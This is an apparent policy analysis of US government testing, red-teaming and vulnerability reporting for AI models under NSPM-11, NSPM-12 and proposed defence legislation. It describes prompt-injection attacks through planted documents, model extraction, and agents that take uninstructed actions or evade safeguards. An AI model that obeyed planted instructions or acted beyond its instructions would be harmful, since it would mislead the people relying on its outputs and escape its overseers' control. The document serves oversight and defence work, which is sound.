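The AI test range is further off than the table might suggest, because officials were due to deliver only a roadmap for it by 3 September and the range itself depends on Congress providing money. (Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the roadmap deadline as 120 days, but the memorandum allows 90.) The memorandum mentions the range in a paragraph about computing facilities, so officials may have in mind a secure place to run models rather than a place to drive vehicles. That would suit the intelligence assistant, which testers could attack there using realistic classified documents, but the supply vehicle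 would still need to be tested in mud. No public account gives a site, an operator or a budget.

A week later, a second White House memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of national security systems, ordered a report on classified cloud services by 10 September. It treated the roadmap as under way, and required the report's writers to coordinate with the people drafting the roadmap. That report does not appear to be public either.

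Sections 6602 and 6603 of the fiscal 2026 defence act give the intelligence agencies their own testing duties. Only Congress can repeal these sections, whereas a president can rescind a memorandum, as Trump did with NSM-25. Section 1533 separately requires the Defense Department to write a framework for assessing models. If the department and the intelligence agencies wrote incompatible methods, a model that passed an intelligence agency's tests might have to be retested before a targeting staff could use it. NSPM-11 should reduce that risk because it calls for standard methods from the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the Mystic Depot project could give both groups the same software to run them.

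### How the NSA works with companies

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to protect AI in national security systems and to help American companies protect theirs. It became the Super Intelligence Security Center after Trump's order on terminology. The NSA (2026) used the new name when it published guidance with CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in October.

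Under NSPM-11, the center may work with willing companies to share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises, vet employees, conduct joint security research, and better protect data centers. For example, the NSA might warn a company that a foreign intelligence service was trying to copy its model by collecting millions of its answers, a kind of model extraction that the memorandum calls a malicious distillation attack. The company might then give the NSA the suspicious queries. Most of these activities protect a company's property. Joint red-teaming, which the memorandum permits but does not require, is the most likely to reveal that a model follows planted instructions.

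The NSA has a second task under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed three days before NSPM-11. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, a few security agencies must build a classified benchmark of how well models carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models exceed a secret threshold and become "covered frontier models". The government asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before they release the models to selected partners. The order is narrower than an idea White House staff had discussed earlier, which was to make the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

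The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to license models. A developer can refuse access but can't stop the NSA from judging its model, and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

A high score on this benchmark means that a model is good at attacking computers, but it is weak evidence of how easily somebody could attack the model. The assistant's model might be useless to a hacker and still leave out a clinic because of a planted document. The NSA could test for both kinds of problem in the same 30 days, but each would need different experiments, and the order concentrates on hacking. Programme offices told that the NSA has tested a model should ask which kind of problem it tested for.

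The access is valuable because testers have little time. If the NSA receives a model 30 days before its first release and the Defense Department meets its goal of deploying new models within 30 days of public release, testers have about 60 days before troops may depend on it. They have longer if selected partners use the model before its public release.

It is unclear how many models the NSA sees. The agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). That month the White House told major developers that the voluntary programme would exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). Government testers can download those models too, but no earlier than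 an enemy can.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. However, the NSA sponsors one of the proposed assessors, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Third-party assessment would also add time and cost, though the centres already have secure buildings and trained staff.

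### What CAISI does, and what has happened to it

CAISI has the longest public record of testing commercial models with their makers' consent. It had early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that the new agreements allow classified testing. CAISI does not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, but its findings could influence when and in what form a company releases a model.

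Companies also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. If a model refuses every question about explosives, testers can't tell whether it could answer them. By testing the model with its usual and reduced safeguards, CAISI can measure both what it can do and how much the safeguards prevent. Programme offices can't apply results from the reduced version directly, because officers will use a version with different safeguards.

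Some of CAISI's work does examine how easily an attacker can manipulate a model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their material. The planted document in the assistant's database is the same kind of attack, but CAISI used simulated office tasks rather than intelligence reports.

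The public can no longer expect reports like that one. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Under the order on terminology, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. The public record does not establish who gave the instruction or why.

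Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please AI companies. Others think that a centre closer to the president could gain influence and money. In practice, the change matters to a programme office if it affects whether the office can still obtain an evaluation. Some agencies may receive CAISI's reports privately, but a small contractor that labels data or builds search software probably cannot.

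CAISI is still working. It wrote October's guidance with the NSA and CISA, and its partner Scale AI published a set of 600 chemistry questions they developed together (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that models often answered even after recognising that the information could be misused. NIST also signed an agreement in August to cooperate on AI with the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agreement might eventually give CAISI's testers more computing power.

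In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including CDAO and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and jointly test models for dangers in fields such as nuclear security, biology, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. The task force included most of the agencies that would need to assess the assistant. Its current status is unclear. The Associated Press's account of CAISI does not mention it, and some of its work may have passed to the NSA.

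### How a finding could travel, and where it could stop

Suppose CAISI's testers find that a certain phrase in a retrieved document makes an unreleased commercial model ignore the rest of the document. The targeting assistant will use this model, as will a search tool at an intelligence agency and a planning tool at an Energy Department laboratory.

CAISI would normally tell the company first, and the company might fix the flaw before release. The company would also want to keep the result confidential, since a rival could use it in a sales pitch and an attacker could exploit the flaw. If the company's agreement with CAISI restricted sharing, the testers might need its permission to warn the three users. A company that expected to fix the flaw within a week might reasonably ask the testers to wait, although the users might already have an older version with the same flaw.

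If the NSA instead found the flaw during a classified test under Executive Order 14409, its director would decide whether to share the assessment with the developer. Withholding it might protect a secret about how the NSA tests models, but the company could then release a model with the flaw to everybody.

Next, somebody has to warn the owners of national security systems. NSPM-12 makes the NSA's director the National Manager for these systems, with a duty to spread information about their vulnerabilities. A single manager greatly simplifies the exchange. If each of $n$ offices had to share findings directly with every other, the number of separate channels would be

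$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 190 for 20 offices. With the NSA in the middle, the 20 offices need one channel each. The drawback is that a finding the NSA wrongly withholds, or fails to understand, may reach nobody.

The NSA may also not know which agencies to warn. NSPM-12 requires every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, but the inventory need only give the number of systems, so an agency can comply without recording which ones contain the flawed model. The NSA would then have to warn every agency and rely on each to work out whether it was affected.

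If a threat or weakness substantially endangers a system's information security, the director can issue an emergency directive telling an agency to take any lawful action to protect the system, even if a contractor operates it. A stolen password would clearly qualify, but it is harder to say whether a model's omission of a clinic from a summary would, if the network remained intact and no secret leaked. NSPM-11 defines AI security to include a system's integrity, which would support action, but an agency's lawyers could argue that a bad summary is a quality problem for the programme office.

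The Committee on National Security Systems can issue binding directives too. Its four members represent the NSA and the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the federal government. The Commerce Department can only recommend an adviser to the committee, so CAISI, the Commerce centre that found the flaw in this example, would have no vote on the response. Commerce still has some influence, because NIST's standards are the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise.

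The warning must finally get from an agency's chief information officer to the people who run the assistant. If the NSA classified it above SECRET, the engineer who maintains the search software might not be allowed to read it. The NSA could issue a version with a lower classification that told engineers to filter out the phrase without explaining how anyone had found it. Four handovers of ten days each would also delay the warning by 40 days. By then the staff might have a newer version of the assistant, which somebody would have to test for the same flaw.

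Reporting after an incident also has gaps. In ten voluntary practices published on 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask companies to tell CAISI and the AI Security Center about "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Under the practices, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An action caused by a document that an enemy planted would therefore not normally count as a control incident, and the company would have to report it as an ordinary cyber incident, if at all. NSPM-11 defines AI incident response more widely, to cover both malfunctions and deliberate attacks, but its published sections don't use the term beyond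 defining it, though the classified annex might.

NSPM-12 orders new rules for reporting incidents in national security systems. The NSA had 60 days to recommend the rules, the committee had 60 more to adopt them, and agencies had another 60 to change their policies. If everyone took the full time, agencies would finish around 9 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the rules by their results.

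A recent case suggests that companies' findings can reach the owners of national security systems when the government considers them urgent. American AI developers disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. On 2 December the NSA told agencies in an advisory to upgrade, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said in a joint statement that they had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*).

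In this case, the agencies warned people without telling attackers where to look. But the weakness was in cryptography that many organisations use, and the companies gained credit by disclosing it. A company that finds a weakness in the model it sells to the Defense Department has more reason not to disclose it, and fewer outsiders could notice the weakness themselves.

### Is NSPM-11 a clear standard or an unfunded duty?

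Nguyen thinks NSPM-11 sets a precise standard by requiring AI to be reliable, robust, steerable (users can shape it to pursue their objectives) and controllable (users can monitor and correct it). He also expects the government to build the means to check these qualities, including independent evaluation, standard methods and the test range. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco also welcomes the range and the plans to hire technical experts.

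NSPM-11 defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. It doesn't specify what level, or how far outside. Under this definition, one tester could fail a supply vehicle because it misses rocks in snow, while another could pass it because it stops safely. Standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) could settle such disagreements, but until agencies have them, the memorandum mostly gives testers a shared vocabulary.

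The memorandum names the officials who must write the methods, the strategy and the roadmap, so Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that no one is responsible for assurance and that it has no funding is partly unfair. But the memorandum doesn't make anyone responsible for the testing that follows. If the Army and an intelligence agency use the same model, no published section requires either of them to test it for both, or assigns anyone to check that one of them did.

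The memorandum's roadmap and its research on reliable AI both depend on appropriations, and a closing provision applies the same condition to the whole memorandum. Officials can write a test method with their existing staff, but they can't build a test range or run thousands of attacks on every new model without more funding. The agencies also have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do this work.

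Other critics doubt that the administration will follow its own rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Horowitz supports much of the text but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers in August called the administration's approach to AI "ad-hoc", as officials were working out secret safety measures with companies.

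Nguyen is the memorandum's strongest defender here, but he also wants Congress to write the memorandum's assurance rules into law and to pay for staff, computing and independent evaluation. He is therefore closer to Kane and Chaudhry on funding than their verdicts suggest. They differ mainly on how much good instructions are worth before they are funded.

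## What happens after a weakness is found?

Once testers or users find a weakness, a programme can retrain the model, add a second sensor or check, restrict the conditions of use, withdraw the system, or accept the risk. Two proposals in Congress would require the Defense Department's programmes and its largest AI suppliers to report such weaknesses, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

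### Five ways to respond

Suppose a printed board beside the track stops the supply vehicle, and the intelligence assistant sometimes presents an old report as current. The assistant makes this error because the search software cuts off each report's header, which contains the date. The model then has to estimate the report's age, and does so badly in about one summary in twenty.

| Choice | Supply vehicle | Assistant | Main drawback |
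|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Add pictures of printed boards to the training data | Train the model to admit when it has no date | May introduce new faults |
| Add a sensor or check | Use radar to confirm that an obstacle is solid | Print each report's date beside the claim it supports | Costs money or time, and may fail too |
| Restrict use | Avoid roads the enemy can reach | Search only reports from the past month | Makes the system less useful |
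| Withdraw | Send trucks with drivers | Have officers search by hand | The old method has its own dangers |
| Accept the risk | Keep driving | Keep using it and warn the officers | Somebody may get hurt |

A programme can combine these choices, and starting with the quickest often makes sense. If the staff produce 40 summaries a day from reports without headers, about two a day will be wrong. If retraining took 60 days, they would produce about 120 wrong summaries in the meantime. If engineers could print the dates on the summaries within three days, only about six wrong summaries would appear without a date to warn the reader, though officers would still have to check the dates.

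The choice of fix also depends on who controls the faulty part. The Army can pay its contractor to retrain the vehicle's model, but a programme office that licenses a commercial language model usually can't retrain it without the supplier's help. The office can change the search software, the model's instructions or the officers' procedures.

### Who signs for an accepted risk?

The authorising official formally accepts responsibility for risks to the security of a system and its network. The official can let the system run while the programme works through a list of repairs with due dates, known as a plan of action and milestones.

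A separate process covers accidents. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard by the harm it could do and the likelihood of that harm. Under the department's long-standing acquisition rules, a service's senior acquisition executive decides whether to accept "high" risks, and the executive in charge of a group of programmes decides on "serious" ones. Programme managers may accept medium and low risks. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The department has been reorganising its acquisition posts, so some of these titles may have changed.

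This arrangement gives a busy programme manager a reason to rate a hazard as medium. The likelihood of a deliberate attack is also hard to rate because it depends on what the enemy knows. For example, the board may be very unlikely to stop a vehicle this month but almost certain to do so after the enemy captures one of the vehicles.

Neither process clearly covers the assistant's fault, because no intruder is involved and any injury would come several decisions later. However, MIL-STD-882E has a category for software that gives safety-related information to a person who then makes a decision, so a safety engineer could reasonably include the assistant. If nobody does, the officers who use it may be accepting a risk that no senior official has seen.

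Whoever signs should record the model version, the permitted conditions and a date for reviewing the decision. Otherwise, people may treat a signature for one version in dry weather as covering the next version in snow.

### Why a fix needs another test

A fix may fail, or may work only against the attack that prompted it. Suppose the board stopped the vehicle in 8 of 20 trials before retraining and in none of 20 afterwards. The testers can be 95% confident only that the board now works less than about 14% of the time. They should also let the red team design a new board for the retrained model, since an enemy would do the same.

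By the same arithmetic, testers would need 59 clean summaries to show any improvement in an assistant that had misdated 5% of them.

Fixes outside the model need tests too. Adding radar might stop the vehicle from halting at a printed board but make it halt at metal litter. Officers might start ignoring the printed dates after a week, and testers would have to watch them at work to find out.

The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text of May 2026 would direct the Defense Department to set requirements for "rapid revalidation" when it updates its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force. Such requirements could shorten the wait for a fix if the department had test cases and staff ready. Without them, programmes would be under pressure to test less.

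### Why software reporting fits AI poorly

When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker normally reproduces it, corrects the code and issues a patch. A public catalogue gives the flaw a number and lists the affected versions, so users can check whether they need the patch. This works well when the flaw is in a known piece of code, can be reproduced reliably and can be fixed.

A weakness in a model may have none of these properties. It may be spread across millions of numbers adjusted in training. A different model trained on similar data may share it, so a list of affected versions would miss some systems at risk. The weakness may also come from how parts combine. The assistant's search software correctly passes on the text of each report, and its language model correctly summarises the text it receives, so each supplier could say its own product works.

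Intermittent faults are easy to dismiss. If the assistant misdates one summary in twenty, an engineer who tries to reproduce the fault ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. A reporting form for AI should therefore have fields for the number of attempts and failures, and for the exact model, instructions and documents used.

Finally, there may be no patch. The supplier might need months to train a new model, which might have the same weakness. Users then need advice on how to limit the harm, and the advice will differ between a targeting staff and an office that uses the model to draft letters.

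Civilian lawmakers have been trying to adapt software flaw reporting to AI. CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) reported on an early attempt. A newer bill, described in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, covers "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws". It would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and help develop common definitions. The need for common definitions suggests that people still disagree about what to report.

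### What the existing disclosure programme covers

The Defense Department has run a vulnerability disclosure programme since 2016. Its Cyber Crime Center receives reports from outside security researchers, checks them and passes them to the organisations that own the systems. The department will not seek to prosecute researchers for looking for weaknesses if they follow the programme's rules.

At first the programme covered public websites. In 2021 the department extended it to all its publicly accessible information systems, including networks, radio communications, connected devices and industrial control systems. The announcement didn't mention AI models.

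A model on a public site probably falls within that scope. A researcher who got a public recruiting chatbot to reveal an applicant's records could report this as a security flaw in the site. But he couldn't lawfully access the assistant on a classified network or test the supply vehicle in a depot. It is also less clear how the programme would handle a report that a chatbot sometimes gives bad advice without any security breach. The existing programme is therefore useful mainly for the department's public-facing AI, which doesn't include the systems most likely to affect a strike.

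### The reporting programme in section 1501

Section 1501 of the House subcommittee text would create a central, department-wide programme. The Secretary would designate an official to receive reports, look for patterns, and issue alerts and recommendations. The official would need timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. This access should help with intermittent faults.

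An AI system would have a reportable incident if it did any of the following:

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degraded mission performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test
- operated in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, even if it did not

The last of these covers near misses, so if the supply vehicle failed to see a soldier who jumped out of the way, the unit would have to report it.

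Section 1501 defines a reportable vulnerability as an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component that could materially affect the mission, compromise the system, endanger people or cause unintended behaviour. This is wider than the usual security definition. A U.S. Senate draft bill (2026), posted in July, limits an AI security vulnerability to a weakness that a third party could exploit. A model that misses rocks in snow would probably count under section 1501 but might not under the Senate draft.

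The designated official would classify each report as needing a department-wide, programme-level or local response. For department-wide and programme-level matters, the official would coordinate whatever action the Secretary considered appropriate, such as repairs, retesting or limits on deployment. Department-wide matters would also require a written corrective action plan, and someone would have to confirm that the programme had carried out the plan before operational use continued.

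That last rule requires confirmation that the measures are in place, but not that they work. A programme could show that it had installed a filter without showing that the filter stopped an attack. The text also refers to the measures in the plan "if any", so a plan might contain none. A requirement to repeat the original attack, along with some new ones, would close most of this gap.

Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at every level could report in good faith. The department could not punish them or take action against their contracts solely because they reported. Without this protection, the small firm that labels the vehicle's recordings might hide a mistake to keep its contract. But the protection applies to retaliation by the department, so it might not help an employee whose own company fired her. Existing law protects contractors' employees who disclose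 some kinds of wrongdoing or a substantial danger to public safety, though a fault in a model may not qualify. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a separate bill that would protect AI companies' staff from retaliation for reporting certain security lapses and dangers.

Section 1501 requires "prompt" reports but sets no deadline. It also provides no money and no start date for the programme. The Secretary would have to report to Congress every year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents and vulnerabilities at each level. These annual reports would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex.

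Another section of the same text would write into law the department's 30-day goal for deploying new models. It would also require a registry of each system's versions and security status. The registry could show the designated official which platforms were running a flawed model, which reports alone might not do.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Section 1501 focuses on what happens inside the department. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, also want more information from suppliers, and introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) on 29 September 2026.

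The bill would cover companies that hold or seek Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill would cover the large frontier developers but not the vehicle's labelling firm.

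These companies would have to tell the department within 72 hours about a development that posed an acute national security risk, such as the theft of a model's weights. The Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. As Vincent reports, companies would also have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model. That period begins when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a company that spent three months deciding whether it was could still meet the deadline.

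The companies would also describe their security measures, disclose past cases when a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the regulations.

Banks is particularly worried about spies. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports his warning that an employee could steal a model's weights, reveal military uses or insert a backdoor. He cited a former Google engineer's conviction for economic espionage, but his letter didn't identify a new case at the companies working with the military. The bill's reporting rules developed from an earlier proposal by Gillibrand, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), and cover faults in the models as well as espionage.

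### Where the proposals stand

The House passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version in June, according to its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the full Senate had not passed it by November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* then described negotiators working on a common text.

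On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a vote on a large package that might include the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that Thune wanted the text released that weekend, before government funding expired on 11 December. Members still disagreed about whether to cut off money for the war with Iran.

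The subcommittee wrote section 1501 in May, and the full committee, the House and the negotiators could each have changed or removed it since. The House-passed version is public, as GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but whether the section stays in the bill, and in what form, depends on the negotiated text, which Congress had not released by 3 December.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill was referred to the armed services committee, and there is no public record of a vote. Some of it may advance in the defence bill. In the Fox clip *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks refers to legislation in that bill on reporting insider threats, but the clip's description doesn't identify the version. If Congress doesn't finish by early January 2027, both proposals will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both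 chambers, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains, and they have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon.

### One finding under current and proposed rules

A captain on the targeting staff opens an original report and finds that it is six years old, although the assistant's summary of it describes the building in the present tense. She tells the programme office. Under current practice, the response depends heavily on the engineer who reads her message. He may try ten summaries, see nothing wrong and close the case.

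If he does reproduce the fault, the programme manager can have the dates printed within days. The authorising official may see no security problem, because nobody broke in. Other commands that use the same search software may not hear about the fault unless somebody thinks to call them. Each may have seen one odd summary and dismissed it.

Under section 1501, the captain's finding would probably count as a vulnerability, and also as an incident if the staff had nearly nominated the wrong building. The designated official could combine her report with similar ones from other commands and use the logs to estimate how often the fault occurs. Together, the reports might reveal a pattern that looked like bad luck at a single headquarters.

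If the official decided that the fault needed a department-wide response, every staff might have to stop using the assistant until the programme confirmed its corrective measures. During a campaign, commanders would press for a lower category or a fix they could adopt in an afternoon, such as an order to check dates. That order might be sensible for a time, but issuing it would not show that tired officers were following it.

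The Banks–Gillibrand bill would add little in this case. The model's supplier might argue that the search software caused the fault, and would not have to report the problem unless it judged it material. The bill would add much more if somebody had stolen the model's weights, because the department would learn of the theft within 72 hours of its discovery.

### Should the department keep a weakness secret?

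Secrecy makes sense when a warning would teach an enemy something useful and give friendly users little protection. A simple model shows what the decision depends on. Let $q$ be the chance that the enemy finds the weakness unaided, $\ell$ the chance that a warning leaks to an enemy who had not found it, and $f$ the share of users who can protect themselves once warned. If an informed enemy harms every unprotected user, sharing reduces the expected harm when

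$$(1-f)\,\big[q+(1-q)\,\ell\big] < q$$

Suppose $q$ is 20% and $\ell$ is 25%. If 70% of users can protect themselves, sharing the weakness lowers the expected proportion of users harmed from 20% to 12%, so the department should share it. If only 20% can, sharing raises that proportion to 32%, and secrecy is better until somebody finds a remedy.

The department can often improve these odds by sharing the remedy without explaining how to exploit the weakness, as the NSA did in its December warning about cryptography. Drivers' units need to know that an unexplained halt may be an ambush and that an operator should check it, but they don't need the pattern on the board. Engineers who maintain similar models need the pattern, or at least enough detail to test for it, so they should get a fuller report through a secure channel.

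The captain's finding is an easier case because the assistant misdates reports even when no enemy interferes. Keeping the fault secret would leave other staffs exposed to it every day and keep very little useful information from an adversary.

Software researchers commonly agree not to disclose a flaw until the maker issues a patch. A weakness in a model may never be fixed, so the same agreement could keep users uninformed indefinitely. The official who restricts a report should set a date to reconsider the restriction, and should send users an interim warning if they could act on it.
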